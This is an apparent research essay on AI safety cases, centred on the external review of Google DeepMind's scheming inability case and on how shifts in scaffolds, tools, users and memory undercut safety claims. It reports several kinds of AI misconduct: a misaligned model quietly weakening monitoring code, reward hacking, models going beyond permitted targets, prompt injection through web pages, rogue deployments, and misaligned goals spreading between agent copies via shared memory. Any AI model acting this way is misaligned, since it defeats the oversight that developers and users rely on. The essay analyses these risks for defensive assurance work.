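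Knight Capital's losses were below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts against the claim. Both incidents were accidents, but if ordinary controls can miss a disastrous mistake, a saboteur who can make a change look like a mistake may not need exceptional stealth.

An argument that relies on oversight in this way is hard to reuse elsewhere because it is closer to a safeguard argument than to an inability argument. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for their invented robotics firm. In safety engineering, the maker of a component often supplies a safety case that customers can build into their own. Google DeepMind's case was of little use to the firm because it covered deployment inside Google, under oversight that a customer does not get with the model. It also addressed only severe harm, whereas the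 firm could not accept a single death or a loss of more than $10 million.

Barrett and colleagues had to propose new controls, such as physical robot limits that the agent's code cannot override. A true inability argument, with no assumptions about oversight, would have been much easier to apply to the firm, but they doubt that anyone can still make such an argument for the most capable models.

### Evidence that goes out of date

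Phuong and colleagues set a limit of immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that this limit is informal and has no measurable criterion. A much more capable model could arrive in the third month and still count as an immediate successor.

The objection is especially serious because, during those four months, Google's researchers are trying to improve many of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe, or at least the ingredients of them. Situational awareness makes an agent better at working independently. Stealth draws on creativity and planning. Deception requires a sense of what other people know and want, which also makes for a better chatbot. The safety case will therefore go out of date if the company succeeds at its ordinary business. A reader should expect the inability to end at some point, and so needs an argument about when it will end and what observation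 would show that it has.

The later Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for these tests because it considered the research too new, so a reader can't tell whether three out of eleven leaves a comfortable margin or almost none. A usable criterion might be that the safety case lapses once a model solves five of the awareness challenges, or once agents keep memory between sessions.

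The reviewers' third counter-case is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes and changes it. Part of the argument concerns configuration management, which means tracking which version of a system is in use and controlling changes to it. Companies update their models between major releases. If a company tests version X and then deploys X + δ, where δ is an update, the evidence for X gives no guarantee about X + δ.

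It is harder still when the model and its context change together. In the notation used earlier, the evidence is about R(X, D0), but the company needs to know R(X + δ, D1). Suppose an update makes a model much better at writing server commands, which is harmless while the model can't access servers. Separately, the company gives its agents access to servers, which would have been harmless with the old model because its commands rarely worked. Two teams could each check their own change and correctly find no problem, yet the changes would be dangerous together.

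Taken literally, the objection would require a full set of tests after every update, which is impractical. A company can instead try to show that δ is small, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers examined a similar earlier version, and Google relied on its own capability evaluations to conclude that the final version was not materially different. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly requires a new assessment of a later external release if the model's capabilities have risen materially and the rise could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. This is a sensible way to handle changes to the model. By itself, though, the rule would miss a change in the model's setting, such as an agent gaining access to a server, because the model's benchmark scores would stay the same.

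The "default oversight" that the safety case relies on can also weaken gradually without anyone deciding to change it. The reviewers describe teams that start by giving an AI system low-risk jobs, such as writing unit tests, and trust it with more as it does well, until nobody fully understands the code it has written. They consider this highly plausible without strong controls, even if the model is aligned. They give low to moderate plausibility to a worse version, in which a misaligned model helps write the company's monitoring and testing software and slightly weakens it. The company then assesses a more capable successor against the weakened standard.

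### Safety cases that begin too late

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues had made a more general complaint, much of which applies to Google DeepMind's case, although they do not discuss it. They compare frontier AI with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout their development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. They argue that in the frontier AI literature, developers test a finished model, find no problem and treat that as the reason it is safe.

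They object to the deployment window proposed by Clymer and colleagues partly because it separates the decision to deploy from earlier decisions. They worry that this could lead to what safety engineers call paper safety, where the document merely rubber-stamps a conclusion. As a sign of the confusion, they cite a 2025 paper by Dillon Bowen and others, which took a safety case to mean that the developer could stop testing once it had one compelling argument.

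The post-release work that Feakins and colleagues call for matters more to the fixed-context premise than the pre-release work. Careful decisions in training may make a model less dangerous in every setting, but they can't show that an email tool added a year later is safe. If the safety case is maintained until the system is decommissioned, someone is responsible for assessing that tool. The example argument in their paper includes controls for development, deployment and the period afterwards, but it is meant to show the overall process, and they don't list the changes of context that should reopen the argument.

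### How much survives if the case is only a sketch

The reviewers could not settle whether the safety case was meant to justify a deployment or was only research, as Google DeepMind could argue. In its framework, Google called its approach to misalignment exploratory, which supports the view that it was only research. But the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the safety case, and Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model, a real product, was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. In November 2025 Google was still using the same threat model and tests as "an additional way of assessing misalignment risk".

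Phuong and colleagues had listed many of the defeaters themselves. They acknowledged that an AI system might act too fast for its overseers, that a company might weaken oversight to save money, and that better scaffolds might improve the test results. The reviewers praise the case for being unusually open about its weaknesses, but Phuong and colleagues neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. Several of the defeaters the reviewers added concern the deployment context, such as information supplied in a prompt, overly broad permissions and memory that builds up over many sessions.

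The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to Google DeepMind. This is fair to the company, which published more of its reasoning than most, but the gaps are still a problem for anyone who has to rely on the conclusion.

Many of the review's criticisms don't apply if the safety case is read only as a sketch. A sketch doesn't have to justify a release, so it doesn't need a hazard log, a numerical estimate of the remaining risk or a list of the teams that will use the model. It can leave the definition of "severe harm" to the next writer, as long as the omission is obvious. It also doesn't need configuration management yet, because it has no versions to track.

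The objection about scaffolds still holds because it concerns the structure of the argument. Phuong and colleagues treat the necessary levels of stealth and awareness as fixed, but both depend on the scaffold and the oversight. Anyone who reuses the structure will repeat the mistake, however carefully they describe their own deployment. The reviewers suggest either testing the whole agent as deployed or narrowing the claim to what the tests covered.

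The complaint about weak evidence also holds, since the model and the tests were real. The complaint about expiry holds too. Phuong and colleagues could have limited their argument to one model at one time, but they extended it to successors. That extension is a prediction about real future models, and it needs support even in a research paper.

Google has since partly provided a measurable limit. The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published ten days before the review, defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company begins periodic assessments of misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal deployments. To reach that level, a model must be able to get around basic oversight, which seems much easier than matching the stealth of the most skilled humans.

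## Recording the deployment context so that a change is noticed

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to draw up their own model of the system before they could judge the argument. A developer can spare later readers that work by recording the baseline context on the day it approves the safety case. Someone who didn't help write the record should be able to compare it with the running product months later and find the differences. An entry such as "The assistant can draft emails but can't send them" is much more useful than "The assistant has standard office tools", because a single sent email would contradict the first, while the second is too vague to check.

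### The eleven components

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* divides a deployed system into a task originator, reviewer, orchestrator, prompt assembly, memory, model core, access policy, tool gateway, monitors, logging and escalation. The reviewers had agents inside Google in mind, but this breakdown fits most products in which an AI system uses tools. They don't say what a developer should record about each component, though the failures they describe suggest much of it.

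The task originator is whoever gives the system work. The record should include how many people can do this, who employs them, what kinds of task they may set, and whether other software can set tasks. If an assistant starts work whenever an email arrives, anyone who knows the address can try to give it instructions.

The developer should list which of the system's outputs or actions a human reviewer must approve, how many each reviewer handles in a day, and what the reviewer is there to do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that vagueness about the human's role obscures the risks, and lists possible roles that include correction, accountability and friction. The phrase "human in the loop" can describe a reviewer who is there to correct mistakes, which takes time and expertise, or one who is there to take responsibility and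 may have neither.

The entry for the orchestrator, or scaffold, needs a version number, the longest run and the largest number of steps allowed without a person's approval, and the number of copies that may run at once.

Prompt assembly gathers what the model sees, including its standing instructions, retrieved documents and earlier messages. The developer should record the version of the instructions, where the documents come from and what kinds of data they contain. Small settings in how the input is prepared also matter. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers for money laundering risks. A misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, and the agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A record that named only the model and its tools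 would have omitted this rule.

The main facts to record about memory are what the system stores, for how long, and whether users or copies of the agent share it. The main facts about the model core are its exact version, any further training, and whether a supplier can replace the model without changing its name.

The access policy determines whose rights the system uses. An assistant limited to each user's rights can read much less than one with its own account that can read everything. The record should also name the people who can grant exceptions, because access often grows through exceptions. The reviewers describe employees who reuse live credentials in a staging environment or turn off confirmation prompts so that an agent can work faster.

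For each tool the model can use through the tool gateway, the record needs separate entries for reading and for acting, along with how far the tool's effects can reach. An entry that says only "email" could mean reading messages, saving drafts, writing to colleagues or writing to anyone.

The developer records each monitor's version and alert thresholds, the share of activity it checks, and who reads its alerts. The thresholds belong in the record because staff may loosen them to get fewer false alarms. The developer also records which events it logs, how long it keeps them, and who can alter them. A gap in logging is hard to find from the log itself, so somebody should compare the number of tool calls at the gateway with the number in the log.

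The escalation entry lists who can block an action, revoke credentials or shut the system down when something goes wrong. It also records how long each step takes and when those people last practised it.

These components don't cover the whole deployment context. The reviewers ask for a separate model of the environment, including how isolated the system is from the rest of the company and the outside world. For a commercial product, the record also needs the deployment surfaces, the total volume of use and the kind of attacker the safety case assumes.

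### A point, an envelope or a worst case

A safety case can define its context as one exact product configuration. Testers can then examine the configuration that will be sold, so the evidence closely fits the claim, and any difference from that configuration shows that the context has changed. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate for business agents that comes close to this. A digital signature ties the certificate to the agent's code, the model version and the version of the ontology, which is a formal description of the industry's concepts and rules. The certificate lapses if any of the three changes.

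Under this rule, a corrected spelling mistake in the code would void the certificate, but a tenfold increase in users would not. A company that had to recertify after every trivial edit would also be tempted to treat recertification as a formality. Tuan and Sanyal present the rule as a design requirement, and their pilot study did not test it.

An envelope covers any configuration within stated limits. Tuan and Sanyal include one in their certificate, with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and a level of autonomy. Their example is an agent that watches for money laundering. It may flag suspicious transactions, file two kinds of report and refer cases to a person, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. It must never tell customers that the bank has reported them. Its autonomy is the third of four levels:

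- L0: the agent suggests, and a person approves every action.
- L1: the agent plans, and a person approves the plan.
- L2: the agent acts within its limits and refers uncertain cases to a person.
- L3: the agent acts alone within its limits and reports afterwards.

Software can check each of the agent's actions against the list of permitted ones, which is an advantage over a prose description. But the five parts leave out the number of users, the agent's memory and the workload of its human reviewers.

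An envelope lets the developer change its product without reopening the safety case, as long as it stays within the limits, but the claim is harder to support. A point statement needs evidence that R(M, D0), the risk from model M in the baseline context, is at or below the threshold T. An envelope E needs evidence that R(M, D) is at or below T for every context D in E. If customers can switch ten connectors on or off, E contains 1,024 combinations. No one will test them all, so the developer has to test the most worrying ones and argue that the rest are no worse.

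Separate limits can also miss dangerous combinations. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes an envelope with five dimensions, including physical conditions, authorisation and social norms. It says that these may interact but treats each as if it can be certified separately, which makes compliance easier to check. But permission to read confidential files and permission to email outsiders may each be acceptable alone, while an agent with both can send the files out. An envelope should therefore list forbidden combinations as well as individual limits.

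A worst-case statement is based on an evaluation that gives the model more tools and effort than any planned product would. If the model can't cause the harm even then, the developer can argue that weaker configurations are safe too. Of the three, this kind of statement gives the developer the most freedom to change the product, but it requires the strongest test results.

### The operational design domain

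Engineers of self-driving vehicles already use envelopes, which they call operational design domains. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines one as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function", a definition taken from the 2018 edition of the standard SAE J3016. The conditions can restrict location, weather and time of day, or require certain road features. A separate standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), covers how to specify a domain through a hierarchy of static and dynamic conditions. For an AI assistant, the list of tools would be a fairly static condition, while the number of users would be a dynamic one that changes by the hour.

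The 2022 text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a manufacturer seeking approval to describe the vehicle's operating domain and explain how the vehicle copes with conditions outside it. The vehicle might slow down, stop safely or get help from a remote operator when it reaches the boundary. The manufacturer also gives the approved software an identification number. An AI developer could similarly number each approved configuration and include the number in every log entry, so that an investigator would know which record of the deployment context applied.

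In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft regulation as closely linking the safety case to monitoring on the road. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to describe the system's operating domain, investigate safety problems in service and report them to the authorities.

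The BSI (2023) glossary also uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions a vehicle may actually meet, and notes that these may lie outside the design domain. A context record needs to cover both domains, so it should include the approved limits and regular measurements of the live product. Without the measurements, the company can't tell whether the deployment is still within those limits.

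Khlaaf proposed extending the design domain to AI systems in general, with categories for the application, the people involved, the interfaces and other points of attack, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the company's assets. Khlaaf argues that, without a defined envelope, general-purpose models have so many possible applications that assessing their risk is intractable. Aviation regulators also certify a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. This is a good reason to distrust an entry such as "general business use". The nearest equivalent in driving is a level 5 vehicle, whose domain ISO treats as unlimited because the vehicle can operate everywhere. A developer who wants an entry that broad needs equally broad evidence.

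The analogy is imperfect because a vehicle's sensors can often detect heavy rain, while an assistant may have no way to tell from a single request that its user belongs to a new group. It may not notice that a familiar folder now contains medical records either. The company has to collect that information from account lists and data inventories. Some users will also deliberately try to get an assistant past its limits, so the company can't assume that the assistant will leave its envelope only by accident.

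### Whether worst-case testing makes the premise unnecessary

Suppose testers evaluate the model in a setting W, and R(M, D) is at or below R(M, W) for every context D that the product will ever have. A good enough result in W would then be good enough for every D, so the safety case would not need the fixed-context premise.

This argument is sound for tools that the testers included. Testers can also cover some future tools indirectly by letting the model run any code, because it can then build rough versions of many tools that nobody has released yet. But the model can't reproduce the accounts those tools connect to, and a payment tool is dangerous mainly because it is connected to somebody's money.

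The argument depends on ranking contexts from less to more dangerous. This is fairly easy for tools, time and computing power, which testers can increase, but much harder for users. An evaluation with expert hackers may be the worst case for cyberattacks, but it provides little evidence about the safety of an assistant that has just become available to schoolchildren, who might follow bad medical advice. Data has no obvious worst case either. A model that failed to break into a network in a test with invented customer files may still disclose a real patient's diagnosis.

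Even a claim about a model's capability can depend on who uses the model. Habli and colleagues discuss a threshold for models that could help a non-expert develop known biological threats. They point out that harm also requires the non-expert to have hostile intentions and the necessary resources. Releasing the model in a new market could change how many such people have access to it without changing its test results.

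A test can also be extreme in one respect and mild in another. For example, testing an agent with every available tool but no memory does not test the worst case for a product that stores information from months of work. A worst-case test of the model alone does not test its safeguards.

Worst-case testing therefore shortens the context record but doesn't replace it. It also helps only if the model fails the tests, which developers can no longer count on for their most capable models. A sensible record gives the exact model version and sets limits on users, data, memory and oversight. For tools, it can rely on a worst-case evaluation if it lists the tools the testers used.

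### A sample record

The following record is for an invented insurance company whose assistant helps employees handle claims. The assistant runs on another company's model. It can find documents and draft letters, but a person sends the letters and makes every payment.

| Component | Baseline at approval | Limit | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task originator | 412 claims handlers, all employees | 600 employees in the claims department; no contractors or automated requests | Weekly count of accounts by department and employer |
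| Reviewer | The handler corrects and approves every letter, about 30 a day | 45 letters a day per handler | Approval log, with time spent on each letter |
| Orchestrator | Version 2.3; autonomy level L0 for letters; up to 20 steps per task | 25 steps or 10 minutes per task; 200 copies at once | Version number and run statistics |
| Prompt assembly | Instructions, version 14; motor and home claims | No medical or personnel records | Monthly sample of retrieved documents |
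| Memory | Notes on open claims, separate for each user | Deletion after 30 days; no sharing between users | Age and owner of every stored note |
| Model core | One dated version, with no further training | Exactly this version | Version number in each response |
| Access policy | The user's own rights, read-only | Never more than the user's own rights | Nightly comparison of permissions |
| Tool gateway | Document search, calculator and letter drafts; connectors to the claims database and document store | No web access, code execution, outgoing email or payments | List of installed tools and their calls |
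| Monitors | Privacy filter, version 5, on all drafts and tool calls | At least 99.5% coverage; no change of alert threshold | Weekly test with planted violations |
| Logging | All prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, kept for 12 months | No unlogged tool calls | Comparison with the gateway's own count |
| Escalation | Two people on call, able to revoke access in 15 minutes | 15 minutes at any hour | Practice shutdown every three months |
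| Environment | Desktop app on company computers; attackers assumed to be dishonest employees | No other surface; no text from outsiders except in claim files | Network records and monthly interview with the product team |

The numbers are illustrative, and the company would have to justify each limit with evidence. A limit of 600 users is of little use unless the safety case contains a reason to think that deployment to 600 users is as safe as deployment to 412.

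Suppose the company had written only "internal use" in the first row. Over the next six months, it opens the assistant to all 2,900 employees and 350 agency workers, and builds a service that passes customers' emails straight to the assistant. "Internal use" still seems to fit, because outsiders can't log in and the assistant still runs on the company's own systems, so a reviewer could tick the entry. With the entry actually in the table, the next weekly count would show the extra users, the agency workers and the automated requests.

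The word "internal" does not distinguish the people who can log in from the people whose words reach the model. The customers in this example have no accounts, but any of them can now write a message that tries to manipulate the assistant. The word also leaves out who bears the consequences of a mistake, which in this company would often be a customer.

Other familiar labels have the same fault. "Company documents" would still be accurate if the insurer bought a health insurance business and copied its patients' files into the document store. The connector and its permissions would look the same, so the table limits the kinds of data as well as the access rights.

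Before approving a record of the deployment context, the company can give it to someone from another team, who tries to think of a change that the safety team would want to know about but that would leave every entry true. Each such change shows that an entry needs rewriting.

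## Working out which changes weaken which claims

When a comparison with the baseline context shows a difference, someone has to work out which claims it affects, since few changes affect all of them. If a company opens an assistant to ten times as many employees, the tests showing that it can't write working malware are as good as before, but the people who read its alerts may no longer keep up.

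Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, offers a way to sort the evidence. For a model to cause harm on its own, it must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed. Alignment evidence, such as audits and records of past behaviour, concerns whether the model would make the attempt. Claims about safeguards and human oversight concern whether a filter, a monitor or a person would stop it. An inability claim is that the attempt would fail even without safeguards or oversight. In cases of misuse, a person supplies the bad intention, but claims about safeguards, oversight and inability work in much the same way.

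A change weakens a claim if the evidence for that claim depended on what changed. This test is often hard to apply because developers don't always know what their evidence depended on.

### Tools and scaffolds

A model's score can rise a long way when only the software around it changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests models in two scaffolds. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% with the adapter. Other models show similar gaps:

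| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

OpenAI found two causes for GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model scored about three times as high with a sixth of the output. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already used both settings, so the benchmark scores had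 understated what those products could do. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize found the same kind of gap in its own tests of the next model.

More reasoning effort did not make up for the weaker scaffold. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard scaffold rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning effort, and the best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Testers who took the maximum-effort score in the standard scaffold as the model's limit would have underestimated it by 37 points.

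Like a harmless puzzle game, breaking into a company's network is a long task in which each step depends on what the earlier ones revealed. An inability argument based on a scaffold that doesn't retain this information could fail in the same way.

Not every new scaffold has this effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own general scaffolds with two commercial ones that the developers had tuned for their models. When the results were resampled many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in a very simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically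 significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times the token budget in Claude Code, 32 million tokens, barely changed the result.

These tests also had limits. METR's agents worked alone, whereas Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check in on the work. METR's versions of the two products were also still rough. Even so, the result is good evidence against assuming that a more elaborate scaffold must be more dangerous.

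The two findings are probably compatible. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lacked something the models badly needed, while the scaffolds METR compared all seem to have included the essentials. If so, the number of features in a new scaffold matters less than whether it gives the model something that was missing in the original tests, such as memory or error messages. Rerunning a sample of those tests in the new scaffold is the surest way to find out.

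AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a longer series of measurements, taken on a set of software engineering problems called SWE-bench. It compares the strongest models' performance in a basic scaffold and in the best scaffold available at the time. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since narrowed, though AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, scores are nearing the benchmark's maximum, or scaffold builders are lagging behind the models. Historically, the newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation. A developer who repeats the capability tests for each new model but never for a new scaffold could miss the larger of the two changes.

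Adding a tool can invalidate one part of an inability argument without affecting another. AISI gave models web search and biology software and asked them to design plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the right sequences online even from vague instructions, but still struggled to assemble a whole plasmid, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. The new tools would have invalidated a claim that the models can't find the sequences, but not a claim that they can't complete the design.

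A model with a tool that runs code can quickly build more tools, so recording the change as "one new tool" can undercount what was added. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold with a code sandbox, the model built its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols.

Some conclusions about risk explicitly depend on the absence of certain changes. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". An important new affordance would undermine that judgement even if the time horizon stayed the same.

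By contrast, in its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic does not rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any route to harm, because the model already has the opportunity to do most of what those routes involve. The argument hardly uses inability claims, so adding a tool would do little damage by weakening one. It would matter for the monitoring, which would have to cover whatever the model does with the tool.

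Developers often change the model and the scaffold together, which makes the cause of any difference harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a new model and an update to the Codex scaffold on the same day. Together they completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination, so a user who supervises by watching the screen now has about half as long to notice a mistake.

### Surfaces

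A new surface can change how the model behaves as well as which filters check it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 compares the model with earlier ones for signs of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Anthropic had greatly increased the kind of training that can encourage this, but found no significant rise except for a moderate increase in over-eager behaviour when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. A company that used the general finding as alignment evidence and then moved the model from a command line to a desktop would be applying that finding to the one setting where Anthropic saw an increase.

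METR's scaffold comparison found a milder case. GPT-5 in Codex would finish a job and then offer to do more "if you want", although it was in an automated test with no user. METR took this as a sign of poor situational awareness and suspected that the lack of dialogue put the model in an unfamiliar setting. Good behaviour in conversation might also fail to carry over, so it is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it runs unattended overnight.

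Claims that rely on safeguards are most obviously weakened when a model is deployed on a surface that lacks them. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. On this evidence, a surface without safeguards would have been a serious problem for the older model and a much smaller one for the newer. OpenAI designed the test and published the result in a launch announcement, so it would be rash to drop a safeguard because of it. But the result shows that the importance of a missing safeguard depends on how good the alignment evidence is.

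Developers don't control every product that uses their models. For example, the company behind Devin, a coding agent, was adding GPT-6 Astra to its own scaffold on the day the model launched. Only safeguards that run on OpenAI's own servers would carry over to Devin's users.

Different deployment surfaces also attract different requests. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. That difference held only for certain categories of malicious request. If a new surface attracts requests from a less protected category, the headline figure for the model's safeguards is weak evidence of how well they will work there.

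Giving a model a browser exposes it to another kind of attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, so an honest user can set off the attack by asking for a summary. A red team that only played dishonest users in a chat window has not tested this, so its results still hold for the chat window but don't support any claim about the browser.

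### Users

More users means more chances for a rare failure, even if the model and its safeguards are unchanged. If testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no misbehaviour, a standard rule of thumb lets them be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. In a pilot with 500 sessions, that allows for at most half a failure on average. But a widely used product has far more sessions. One study by Anthropic sampled about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people over roughly six months. Across that many sessions, the same test result would be compatible with up to 400 failures on average. The evidence for the failure rate is as strong as before, but the claim that the rate is low enough has to be reassessed for the larger number of sessions.

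Wider access can also introduce categories of harm that a safety case had good reason to leave out. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 covers eight routes to harm, including sabotage of research at other AI companies and of decisions in major governments. The later report on Mythos Preview covers six and omits those two. Anthropic explains that it left out risks from external use because only a small set of outside customers had access. That was sensible for such a narrow context, but the report's conclusion that risk is very low would not carry over to a general release without more work.

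Access can widen quickly. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and planned to open it within days to paying ChatGPT users, developers using the API and Amazon's cloud customers. A safety argument that relied on who the first users were would have held for only about a week.

The kind of user matters as much as the number. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. A company that had piloted its assistant with trained virologists could easily have missed this effect, because virologists can already write such protocols. An inability claim such as "the model gives no serious help" applies to a particular group of people, so it needs new evidence when the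 group changes.

Uses may change along with users. AISI reports that more than one in three people in the UK have turned to AI for comfort or companionship. If a company opens an office assistant to the public, some people will confide in it, even if the product description mentions only office work.

Oversight can weaken even if the same people keep using the same product. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's study of its users, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covered everyone who signed up after 19 September 2025 and used the tool interactively. The older a user's account, the more often they let the agent run without manual approval. The increase was gradual, which suggests that trust built up slowly, though Anthropic adds that some people may just have been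 adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who dislike working with an agent are also more likely to stop using it, which would make long-standing users look more trusting than newcomers even if nobody had changed their mind.

The study also concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. If that is right, autonomy could grow considerably without a new model or feature, and a developer who watches only for releases would miss it.

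Approval can also become a formality. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving. Users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably routine. If only 30 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, the 30 that users refused might be exactly those. But a safety case can't use the approval rate as evidence that reviewers catch dangerous requests.

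Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default on several of its plans, which lets the agent proceed without these approvals. It says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic chose the measures and sells the product, but the claim is plausible because tired reviewers pay little attention.

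The safety case claim "a person approves every command" is now false for anyone who accepts the default, even if the product has become safer. The developer has to replace it with a claim about auto mode, supported by evidence about auto mode. Changes like this are easy to overlook because people rarely expect an improvement to weaken an argument.

### Integrations

A documented integration failure involves Grok, the model xAI connected to the social network X. For a time, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts there. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats this as an odd character trait that spread through the internet during deployment.

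A bizarre answer that would usually reach only one person in a private chat can reach many people on a social network, and the model may read it later when answering another question. Letting a model read and write in the same place therefore creates a feedback loop that is absent from ordinary testing, which covers one conversation at a time. The same loop can arise when an assistant edits a company wiki or many agents work in one code repository.

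The loop does not make the model more capable, so most inability claims still hold. The alignment evidence is weaker because it came from conversations in which the model had not been reading its own worst output. Safeguards are less effective if they check each post alone and cannot detect hundreds of posts drifting in the same direction.

Other integrations mainly increase the damage a mistake can do. AISI found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. The argument in the debate sketch described earlier depended on the most damage a single bad decision could do. Connecting an agent to a bank account immediately raises that maximum, so the context is no longer low-stakes even if the error rate in the safety case is still correct.

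### Memory and shared state

Most alignment tests examine a model at the start of deployment. Redwood Research argues that this is no longer enough, because an AI system that starts with good motives could develop dangerous ones during deployment and spread them to other copies. One copy might receive an unusually ambitious task and conclude that gaining more power or resources would help. Testers would be unlikely to see this, because it is rare and may occur only with the computing power and access the system has in deployment. That copy could then leave traces in a memory file, a shared codebase or standing instructions, and other copies that read them could adopt the same motives.

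Redwood Research argues that the behavior of current models may change during deployment even if they keep nothing between requests except what someone puts in their prompts, since whoever controls a model's prompt can change how it behaves, and an agent with enough access could edit other agents' prompts. Ambitious goals would also tend to persist, because a system with such a goal benefits from recruiting more copies to work on it.

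Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way AI systems might soon become consistently hostile, but still thinks it quite unlikely with current models, which are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. The evidence is limited. Grok's case shows that a trait can spread, but that trait was very conspicuous, and nobody has reported a hidden goal spreading this way through a real deployment.

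One of the suggested routes is a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. If so, a safety case that dismisses spreading misalignment because agents are clumsy will soon be out of date.

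Redwood Research compared recent safety documents from five companies and found that only Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview discussed this kind of spread. The report's later sections assessing overall risk did not refer to it. Anthropic's main reason for not worrying was that the model isn't good enough at planning and carrying out a long, stealthy operation. The claim about alignment during deployment therefore rests partly on an inability claim, and anything that makes the model better at long tasks weakens both claims.

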